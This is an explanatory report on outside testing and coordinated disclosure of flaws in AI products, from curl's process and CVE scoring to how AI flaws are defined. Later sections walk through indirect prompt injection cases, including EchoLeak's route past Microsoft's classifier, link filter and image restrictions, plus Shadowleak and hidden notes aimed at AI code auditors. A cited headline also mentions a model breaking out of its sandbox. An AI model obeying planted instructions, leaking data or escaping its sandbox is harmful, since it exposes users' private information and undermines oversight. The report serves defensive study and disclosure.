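# Outside Security Assessment of AI Products and Third-Party Disclosure of Their Flaws

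## How software flaws are reported, and what an AI product consists of

Companies that build AI systems test them before and after release. People outside those companies also test them, sometimes by invitation but often without one. When the tester is neither the product's developer nor its customer, this is called third-party assessment. If the tester finds a flaw, the next step is disclosure, in which the tester tells the developer, the developer ideally fixes the flaw, and the public hears about it at some point.

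Both practices come from software security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, and its staff recorded what they had learned in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). A vulnerability usually means a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Publishing before a remedy exists gives attackers the advantage until one appears, but if nobody ever publishes, the people who run the software don't know that they need to protect themselves. Householder and colleagues doubt that any formula balances these risks exactly right.

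The finder is the person or group that discovers the flaw and usually also reports it. The vendor makes or maintains the product. Sometimes a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, passes reports between them. Deployers run the software and have to install any fix.

### One bug, from discovery to publication

The free program curl moves data to and from servers. A small team maintains it, and a great deal of other software relies on it. Users can keep login names and passwords for servers in a file called .netrc, so that curl can log in without asking for them. Suppose the file holds Bob's password for a server but nothing for Alice, and someone tells curl to connect to that server as Alice. Curl should find no password, but according to OSV's *password leak with netrc and user in URL* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, it could use Bob's password instead.

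Whoever noticed this reported it on HackerOne, a commercial website where finders submit flaws to the organisations that can fix them. Under curl's disclosure policy, a report filed there reaches only a few trusted people. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) says a good report has a summary of the problem, the smallest demonstration that triggers it and some assessment of the impact. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guide with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies also want finders to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm that it exists.

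The next step is triage, in which the recipient first checks whether a report is valid, in scope and urgent. At curl, someone on the security team replies so that the finder knows a human has seen the report. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or explains why not. It rejects many reports of real bugs. It doesn't count small memory leaks as vulnerabilities, nor most crashes that a malicious server can cause, because such a server can already do comparable damage in other ways. The team accepted the password bug and rated it Low, the lowest of its four levels, which is for problems that are hard or unlikely to trigger. This bug occurs only when the user has a .netrc file, the address includes a name but no password, and the file has an entry for somebody else on the same server.

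The severity rating also determines whether a flaw is repaired in private. If it is High or Critical, curl's security team and the finder work on it in a private copy of the code until a release is ready. For anything lower, the maintainers now ask the finder to move the conversation to the project's public issue tracker, where anyone can help. CISA and its partners advise vendors to let the finder check the fix and to search the product for other flaws of the same class.

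While the fix is in progress, the maintainers draft an advisory, a public notice that describes the problem, the versions it affects and what users can do about it. They also classify the flaw, give it an identifying number and credit the people involved. The GCVE database entry for another 2026 curl bug lists Daniel Wade as the finder and Stefan Eissing as the developer who fixed it.

No more than seven days before a release, the maintainers warn a closed mailing list of people who package software for Linux and similar systems, so they can prepare their own updates. A period in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret is called an embargo. If the maintainers fixed the flaw in private, they publish the new code at most 48 hours before the release. They then release the new version and the advisory together. For the password bug, they did this on 24 June 2026, and version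 8.20.0 was the last one with the flaw. The maintainers eventually publish the original reports too, including the ones they rejected.

Deployers also have to act, because a patched version of curl protects only those who install it. Users have less reason to update quickly if they don't know what an update repairs. This is one reason CISA and its partners tell vendors not to make silent fixes, in which the vendor repairs a flaw but leaves it out of the release notes.

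Reporting and fixing a flaw can involve only a finder and a vendor. A coordinator becomes useful when the finder is inexperienced, when many vendors share the flaw, or when the finder and vendor disagree. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can act as a coordinator. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, its analysts check a report for duplicates, study the risk with the vendor, help arrange a fix, sometimes allow time for users to install it, and then try to have everyone publish at the same time. If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, even if there is no patch.

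Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that vendors release patches faster once a flaw has been made public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, they analyzed data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, another source of vulnerability reports. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a vendor that hasn't yet released a patch is to release one at any given moment. Disclosure raised that likelihood by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

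Private and public reporting are hard to compare because flaws are not assigned to them at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) is a blog re-analysis of the same data, which cover 2001 to 2003. Its raw curves instead show vendors patching privately reported flaws sooner. The blogger suggests that the most dangerous flaws tend to be reported privately and that vendors hurry to fix them. After allowing for severity, the blogger concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35 percent longer to patch. This appears to be a mistake, because in a model of this kind a ratio above one means that the patch arrives *sooner*, so the figure, taken at face value, favours private reporting. The underlying estimates also change direction between 2001 and 2003, and the model fits poorly, so the re-analysis is weak support for either side.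 Arora and colleagues' result is better evidence, but it concerns vendors patching ordinary software more than twenty years ago.

### What CVE, CWE and CVSS each do

The password bug is CVE-2026-8926. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one number, so that a vendor, a newspaper and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same bug. The non-profit MITRE launched the catalogue in 1999 with US government sponsorship, as MeriTalk reports, and still runs it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign many of the numbers, often for their own products, and curl is one of them. There were 502 of these authorities by the end of March 2026 and about 327,000 records in the catalogue by mid-April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

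CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a list of *types* of mistake. The password bug belongs to CWE-522, "Insufficiently Protected Credentials". The bug that Wade found belongs to CWE-416, "Use After Free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A CVE number identifies one bug in one product, while thousands of unrelated bugs can share a CWE number. A vendor that keeps seeing the same CWE number in its own advisories can learn which type of mistake its programmers tend to repeat.

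The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an association of security teams called FIRST, rates the severity of flaws. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw (can an attacker reach it over a network, does the victim have to do anything, what does the attacker gain), and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. CISA and its partners want CVSS details in every CVE record, but the curl maintainers refuse to supply them. They consider CVSS broken because it often misses what matters about a flaw, and they say that choosing between four severity levels is hard enough. Other organisations score curl's bugs anyway. So even for ordinary software, people who agree that a flaw is real may disagree about how severe it is.

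CVE is under some strain. Its federal funding almost ran out in April 2025. A year later Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official whose branch works with the programme, told a conference that the money was secure and that funding had "never been an issue". But Katie Noble, a CVE board member who works at Intel, had recently said that funding was still a large problem, according to IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026). The growing number of records is also a worry, since AI tools now help people find bugs much faster. The programme had published more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by 18 September, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites one forecast of 96,000 for the year. Cerkovnik wants AI companies to be better represented in the programme.

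### Accepting reports and paying for them

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement of how to report a flaw, what testing the vendor allows and what the finder can expect in return. A bug bounty is a programme that pays finders for valid reports. A vendor can have a policy without a bounty, though people often confuse the two, perhaps because the same websites host both.

The curl project began paying a bounty for vulnerability reports in April 2019, according to LWN's *Stenberg*, a short news item. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, closed the scheme in January 2026, as *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) told the project's mailing list. He was tired of "never-ending slop submissions", worthless reports that could take a long time to disprove, and of finders who tried to twist whatever they had into a critical vulnerability. The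 project moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time, decided within weeks that this had been a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) made clear that the bounty would not return. When the password bug became public, curl therefore had a detailed disclosure policy but did not pay for reports.

A bounty draws attention to a product and rewards work that people might otherwise not do. It also attracts submissions from people who want the reward but have nothing to report, and someone has to read them. Whether a vendor pays bounties is a poor guide to how well it handles reports.

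### The layers of an AI product

Anyone can still download curl 8.20.0 and reproduce the flaw that makes it fetch the wrong password. Flaws in AI products are harder to isolate, because several parts, often from different companies, work together to produce each result.

Suppose a small software firm sells an email assistant. The firm rents access over the internet to a language model, a program that a separate AI developer has trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A user types, "Tell my landlord I'll pay on Friday." The firm's software looks up the landlord's last message, combines it with the user's request and the firm's standing instructions, and sends all three to the model. The model returns a draft and a request to use the "send" function. The software shows the draft to the user, and the message goes out after the user clicks to approve it.

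| Layer | In the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that writes the draft and asks to use tools | The AI developer |
| Safeguards | Training that makes the model refuse harmful requests; a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers); the approval click | The AI developer for the first two, the firm for the click |
| Application | The firm's code, its standing instructions and the screen the user sees | The firm |
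| Tools and data | The mailbox, the address book, the calendar and the "send" function | The user, the mail provider and, for incoming mail, anyone who writes to the user |

Suppose the assistant sends the landlord's message to a stranger. The firm's code may have mixed up two contacts, an ordinary bug much like curl's. Or the model may have chosen the wrong name, the address book may have been out of date, or the approval screen may not have shown the recipient. These causes look identical from outside, so the finder may not know which company to tell. The CERT Coordination Center similarly notes in the current web edition of its guide that AI systems can have all the traditional software problems, plus others that arise from training data, the model, or how people deploy and use it.

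One version number was enough for the curl bug, but a developer needs more than a model's name to fix a flaw in an AI product. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts, nine of them at AI developers. The developers stressed that one model reaches people by many routes. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has several families, versions and modes, and is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. A developer therefore needs to know the model, the version, the access channel and, because local laws vary, the user's location. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box.

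However, the email assistant and its model run on the companies' own servers, so a fix can reach every user at once without deployers having to install anything. The old version may disappear at the same time, though, and a finder could then no longer run it to show what it did.

The layers also affect who counts as an outsider. In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer tests a product it buys or is considering buying. In a third-party assessment, someone who is neither the developer nor a customer tests the product. The firm that sells the email assistant is a first party when it tests its own application and a second party when it tests the model it rents. A university researcher with no stake in the sale is a third party when testing either one.

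## What counts as a flaw in an AI system

Anyone who tests an email assistant for an afternoon will see it make mistakes, such as misreading a date, inventing a meeting or sending a genuine message to the spam folder. The finder has to decide which of these failures to report, and the recipient has to decide which ones to act on. At least four definitions of a flaw are in use, and they lead to different decisions even in ordinary cases.

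### Four definitions

The narrowest definition of a flaw is the usual one from software security: a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could use it to read something private, change something they have no right to change, or stop the system from working. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, still contain this definition.

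*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) starts from CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Some policies are implicit because they are too obvious to write down, such as the rule that strangers may not read a user's mail. The CVE rules now contain this wording alongside the older test, so the two definitions overlap a good deal.

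Many complaints about AI concern problems such as bias, which fit neither definition well. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed the wider term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is what the developer says the model is for and how well it should perform. Scope is where its intended use ends, including its known limitations. Both belong in the model card, a document that developers publish alongside a model. This means the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model but not in another.

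Longpre and colleagues use the broadest definition in FLARE-AI, their reporting form. They define a flaw as anything that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other "undesirable effects" of using an AI system. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach has already happened, and a hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define a vulnerability in the same words as a hazard, noting only that safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability".

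Reporters state on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Their answers determine which of four types the report falls under: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

### Six failures under each definition

| Failure | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Breach of a security policy | Outside intent and scope | Broad flaw |
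|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter misses one spam email | No | No | No, if misses stay within the expected rate | Doubtful |
| A repeatable method gets spam past the filter | Usually not | Yes | Yes, unless the card lists it as a known limit | Yes |
| A jailbreak affects only the user's own session | No | Only if the broken rule is a security policy | Depends on the card | Yes |
| An injected instruction makes an assistant leak mail | Yes | Yes | Yes, for an assistant meant to keep mail private | Yes |
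| A hiring model is biased | No | No | Depends on the tolerance in the card | Yes |
| A model invents a fact | No | No | Depends on the use and the error rate | Yes, if it breaches a stated or implied policy |

Only the leaked mail is a clear flaw under all four. An attacker sends the user a message containing instructions, and the assistant follows them and leaks the user's private mail. Even here, people disagree about where the flaw is, since a chatbot without access to anyone's mail may follow the same instructions and leak nothing. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group drafting guidance on CVE numbers for AI stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Similarly, NVIDIA argues that a model is "behaving as expected" when an attack extracts its training data, and wants the protection built into the surrounding system. The data has still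 leaked, though NVIDIA may be right about who should make the repair.

The spam filter is harder to classify. Under the CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Past practice was uneven. As Cattell and colleagues recount, a flaw that let outsiders copy a detection model made by Proofpoint, an email security firm, received a CVE number. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the bypass received no CVE number.

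A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If it affects only the user's own session and exposes nobody else's data, whether it is a vulnerability depends on whether the rule it breaks is a *security* policy. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and invented facts from its policy on CVE numbers and directs people to other channels. Another vendor could decide differently, and under the CVE rules other numbering authorities should normally accept a vendor's view that its product has a vulnerability. Even a jailbreak that affects no other user's session can endanger people who have never used the product, for example by helping someone build a weapon.

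Nobody has broken into the hiring model. Spring and colleagues explicitly leave fairness out of their discussion because it is not usually a security question. For Cattell and colleagues, whether the model has a flaw depends on what its model card claims. If the developer claims that the model is unbiased and allows for no error, any uneven result is strictly a violation, though a small one within industry standards might not earn official recognition.

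Invented facts raise a similar problem. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that language models had made up. Nobody had attacked the models, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. The paper asks whether such harm simply reflects the known failure rate or is a sign of a deeper problem that somebody should disclose.

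### Why AI strains the older idea

One demonstration was enough to prove the bug in curl, because curl should never send Bob's password when it is logging in as Alice. A spam filter, however, makes mistakes even when it works as designed. Cattell and colleagues argue that even thousands of missed emails may require only an update to the training data, while a simple method for evading the filter may require new defences. A single example is also enough for outputs that a developer considers unacceptable even once. For most other failures, the finder has to give some evidence of how often they happen.

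Hosted models also change without notice. A finder who can't reproduce yesterday's result may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or an unrelated update hid it. The flaw may come back in a later version. Cattell and colleagues want recipients to keep the finder's examples and rerun them periodically. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in an early study that some systems adapt to each user, so a flaw might exist in only one person's version.

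It is also less clear what would count as a repair. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or stop offering it for a certain purpose. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* acknowledges that in conversations with the AI community it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. CSET found that patches for machine-learning systems often fixed only part of the problem and could be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommended telling users as well as vendors about flaws, since users might have to protect themselves.

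### When a sample shows a breach

Cattell and colleagues give an example of a model card for a malware detector. The vendor states a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning the detector misses one malicious file in ten, and a false positive rate of 0.001, meaning it raises a false alarm on one harmless file in a thousand. The rates apply to the accumulated data of each customer with more than 100 devices.

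If a finder sends a vendor 13 malicious files that the vendor's detector missed, the files alone don't prove a flaw, because a detector that meets its stated detection rate will still miss many files. The vendor also needs to know how many files the finder tried and how the finder chose them.

If the finder drew *n* malicious files at random from a customer's data, and the true miss rate is exactly 10 percent, the chance of seeing *k* or more misses is

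P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n−i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i files out of n. A small chance means that luck is a poor explanation for the result.

| Malicious files tested | Files missed | Miss rate | Chance of at least this many misses if the true rate is 10% | Good evidence of a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | About 20% | No |
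| 100 | 20 | 20% | About 0.2% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 130 | 13% | About 0.1% | Yes |

The first and last rows have the same miss rate, but only the larger sample is big enough to show a breach. Showing a breach takes even larger samples when errors are rare. Three false alarms in 1,000 harmless files would be triple the stated rate, yet a detector that meets its target would produce at least that many about 8 percent of the time.

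All of this depends on the sample being fair. Someone could test 1,000 malicious files, find 100 misses and submit only those. The report would then show a detector that failed every time, even though it had performed exactly as stated.

Suppose a finder deliberately evades a malware detector by disguising 100 malicious files, and 95 get through. This shows a repeatable bypass, but it doesn't show that the detector misses more than 10 percent of the files customers normally encounter, since few of those may be disguised this way. Spring and colleagues suggest that a stated error rate could serve as a security policy, and that an attacker breaches it by supplying large numbers of inputs that would otherwise be rare. Under the approach of Cattell and colleagues, the vendor could have ruled the report out in advance. One of their sample scope statements lists "binary packing", a way of disguising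 programs, as a known weakness that the vendor doesn't plan to address.

McGregor and colleagues describe a trial of this approach at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts to find a flaw. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first check, most often because a report gave another example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

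The reviewers then began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, so after the first day the reviewers accepted jailbreaks only at the $500 level. This frustrated one security engineer, who had relied heavily on single jailbreaks. After several conversations with the reviewers, he learned to build a broader case, and he left with $2,350 of the $7,400 the organisers paid out.

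So at least some hackers can quickly learn to write statistical reports when reviewers are in the room to help. An online form doesn't offer that help. The trial also wasn't independent, since the vendor's staff and two of the three people who had proposed the approach co-wrote the paper.

A high standard of proof also has drawbacks. Cattell and colleagues worry that vendors could reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check. In the malware example, the vendor is much better placed than the finder to see customers' data. FLARE-AI makes statistical evidence optional, so finders can report something serious even if they can't run a thousand tests.

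### If machine-learning flaws had CVE numbers

Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, as flaws in other software do. They ran this thought experiment twice, once for an algorithm and once for particular trained models.

Gradient descent is a standard way to train a neural network by making many small corrections that reduce its errors. An attacker can alter an input so that a classifier trained this way puts it in the wrong category. CERT/CC had published a note on this problem, but the problem had no CVE number. The paper applied the CVE rules of the time and concluded that the problem seemed to deserve one. A single number would cover every affected product, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent.

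They then tried to score it with CVSS, which rates the reasonable worst case. For some products, an attacker could attack over a network without an account or any action by the victim. Fooling the model could also affect the machine around it, for example by making a car change lanes and crash. The score was 10.0, the maximum, even though they assumed no loss of confidentiality. They suspected the problem lay with CVSS. An algorithm has so many possible uses that it is hard to say which worst case is reasonable.

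Several people at CERT/CC thought the problem with gradient descent belonged in CWE, the list of types of mistake, and should not get a CVE number. Gradient descent has no owner who could repair it, and many organisations require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number. The only known remedy was to put other protections around the model.

For trained models, the example was a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely used object detectors, and the authors called its imaginary entry "CVE-tee". Here they could give operators more specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a pattern. But an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any trained model of the time, so every machine-learning product would have gone on sale with open CVE entries. The authors didn't think this was necessarily bad, because it would make people think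 carefully before relying on such models for security. They worried, though, that researchers would share fewer models if a CVE number seemed to discredit a model.

They called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary" and made no strong recommendation. The extra volume looked manageable, at no more than several hundred entries a year when the catalogue was growing by about 20,000 a year. CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models, was a possible precedent.

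Under the current CVE rules, numbering authorities may not base the decision to assign a number solely on whether a product uses AI, and they should assign one when they can't reach a clear decision. But the rules' exemption for imperfect detection could exclude many of the fooled classifiers that Spring and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers. The CVE catalogue, which was built for software that people install, will therefore miss many flaws in hosted AI, even those that meet its definition of a vulnerability.

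### Does a wide definition make every complaint a flaw?

People dislike many kinds of AI answers, and almost anyone can argue that an answer breaches some implied policy. If every such complaint counts as a flaw, the people who receive flaw reports may end up like curl's maintainers, reading worthless reports while serious ones wait. Complaints about bias are particularly hard to judge. Cattell and colleagues note that a moderation system may appear politically biased because one group breaks the rules far more often than another.

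Longpre and colleagues accept every kind of report because they don't want to miss important ones at the start. Accepting a report doesn't mean agreeing with it, and the questions on their form help recipients sort the reports. They also acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value judgements about how AI should behave, and that others may dispute theirs. This is a reasonable defence of a reporting form, but recipients still need a way to reject reports.

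Cattell and colleagues want the model card to define what counts as a flaw. The developer would write a short statement of purpose and add as many precise measures as possible. For an image generator, the purpose might be to produce pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. One measure might be whether the generator shows people in a given profession at the demographic rates found in the United States. The developer would also list known problems that it can't or won't fix within a year. Under such a card, clumsy drawings of hands wouldn't be a flaw, but wrong demographic rates in a large and fair sample of pictures would be.

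A system's card has to cover the whole product. If a language model can produce hate speech but a separate filter blocks it, the developer can admit the problem in the model's card and still promise in the system's card that users won't see it. At DEF CON, the reviewers discovered that they had connected OLMo to its filter, WildGuard, more permissively than they expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Many flaw reports reflected this setup, although participants couldn't see it.

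The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card, so a product whose developer promises less will have fewer flaws. McGregor and colleagues write, "Without affirmatively stating design intent, there is no way to show violation". Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a Mistral model meant as a component for other people's systems. They consider Mistral's card too incomplete for a process like theirs.

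OLMo's card had the opposite problem, because the organisers had deliberately filled it with claims that the model couldn't meet. It covered all common uses of language models, which one policy researcher took to include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up, and the reviewers changed the card to exclude that use. McGregor and colleagues believe that this makes further incidents involving invented case law much less likely among responsible users. However, they didn't measure the effect, and the change doesn't help lawyers who never read the card.

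McGregor and colleagues use the term denylisting for when a vendor leaves most uses open and forbids those that prove unsafe. Under allowlisting, the vendor names the permitted uses and rules out everything else. Allowlisting is closer to how safety engineers work, since they gather evidence that a system is safe for a particular use, but it fits poorly with how companies promote general-purpose models. McGregor and colleagues think a combination is probably best.

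With either kind of list, a vendor could exclude a use that millions of people rely on. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a "common use" clause. Once a use passes a threshold, such as a percentage of users or number of deployments, the vendor would add it to the card at a regular review, perhaps every three or six months. People could then report flaws in that use even if the vendor never intended it. If enough people asked a general chatbot about their symptoms, for example, its developer could no longer dismiss reports of dangerous medical answers as out of scope. Cattell and colleagues would eventually like an independent body to keep a shared, numbered list of common uses, like CWE's list of weaknesses.

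They leave the threshold open. The vendor of a hosted model usually has the best figures on how people use it, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a use had become common. A popularity threshold also does little about uses that are rare but dangerous. Very few people will ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, but a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a report about that because the card doesn't mention it. For such cases, the implied safety policy in the FLARE-AI definition is a better test than the card.

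## The flaws that outside disclosure would target

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product needs to know whether the recipient of the report can reproduce it, who can fix it, and who might be harmed in the meantime. The answers depend mostly on the kind of flaw. Some flaws are bugs like those in curl, which a single owner can fix with a single patch. Others result from how language models work, and developers have made them less common but have not eliminated them.

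### Ordinary bugs and unsafe model files

The software around a model can fail like any other software. In March 2023, a bug outside the language model let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the bug to redis-py, a free library that its servers used to fetch stored data quickly. The same bug may have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during one nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and worked with the library's maintainers on a fix.

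Model files are a less familiar source of bugs. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, which a developer can release as a file. For years the usual format was Python's pickle. A pickle file can hold commands as well as numbers, and the computer may run them while opening the file. So people who open a model from a stranger may be running the stranger's program without knowing it.

PyTorch, a free toolkit that many developers use to build models, has a restricted loading mode that is supposed to prevent model files from running commands. In 2025 its maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run commands even in that mode. They fixed it in version 2.6.0, which deployers then had to install. A newer format called safetensors avoids the problem because it has no place for commands.

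Curl's reporting process suits these flaws well, and AI tools are getting very good at finding them. In Anthropic's own test, its Mythos 5.2 model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Indirect prompt injection, from planted text to leaked data

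In a prompt injection, text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The injection is indirect if the attacker plants the text where the model will later read it, rather than sending it to the model directly.

Suppose an attacker writes to someone who uses the email assistant. The message looks routine, but it contains a request for the user's bank details, worded so that the assistant might act on it. Nothing happens when the message arrives. Three days later the user asks for a summary of the week's mail, and the firm's software sends the messages, including the attacker's, to the model. The model treats the planted text as another request. It finds the bank details in the mailbox, which it has permission to search, and puts them somewhere the attacker can see.

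If the model tries to email the user's data to the attacker, requiring the user to approve the email might protect them, if they read what the screen shows. But an assistant may be able to send data out without needing approval. For example, to display a picture from the web, the user's device has to request it from a server, and that request can carry information.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, names three conditions that together make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. He calls them the "lethal trifecta" and had already seen the pattern in a dozen products. The email assistant meets all three, as does almost any assistant useful for handling mail.

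EchoLeak, the flaw Willison was writing about, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim discovered the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack, which began with a single email to an employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the email's instructions.

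Microsoft had several defences in place. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but this email got past it by reading like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in one particular format. A link would leak the data only if the employee clicked on it, so the researchers had the answer include an image, which the employee's browser fetched automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from elsewhere on request.

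Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details came out on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although their descriptions of it agree.

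Copilot had leaked mail in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and about six months later Aim reported a version that needed no click.

Other companies' products have had the same weakness. In an attack called Shadowleak, an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send the contents to an attacker's website. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers and not the user's computer, the logs of the user's employer might not have recorded it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

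By 2026 attackers were also planting text for AI systems that read code. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts on its own platform with hidden notes meant to persuade AI tools that check code for abuse that the scripts were harmless. The attackers wanted a wrong verdict rather than a leak, and their intended victim was the owner of the AI tool. Cloudflare then added similar notes to 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. In the most vulnerable model, a modest number of notes cut the detection rate from 90 to 67 percent. Very large numbers of notes worked less well on some models, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious.

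### Why models confuse instructions with data

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a much older flaw in websites that use databases. A visitor types database commands into a form field, such as the surname box, and a carelessly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

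A language model has no such separation. The firm's instructions, the user's request and the landlord's email reach it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the model predicts what comes next. Training can make it more likely to obey the firm than the landlord, but the software doesn't enforce this learned tendency as a rule.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two misleads people into expecting a similar fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he doubts anyone can fully fix it in a language model. He is also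 wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm found a similar weakness in retraining a model on known attacks. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool broke into 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other broke into 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies with three new attacks.

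The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its weakest result, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other copy. Luck could explain part of that gap, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think the tools kept reusing a few tricks in new words, so the larger collection taught the model little extra. If they are right, a thousand successful prompts may be evidence of only one flaw, and a developer who trains against all of them may still not have fixed it.

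One training method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 hardest tasks.

The more dependable repairs are therefore in the application. David C passes on the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. The email assistant could still summarise a stranger's message, but it couldn't search the mailbox while doing so. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included an option to stop Copilot from reading outside messages in some situations. Using that option makes Copilot less useful, because some of those messages matter.

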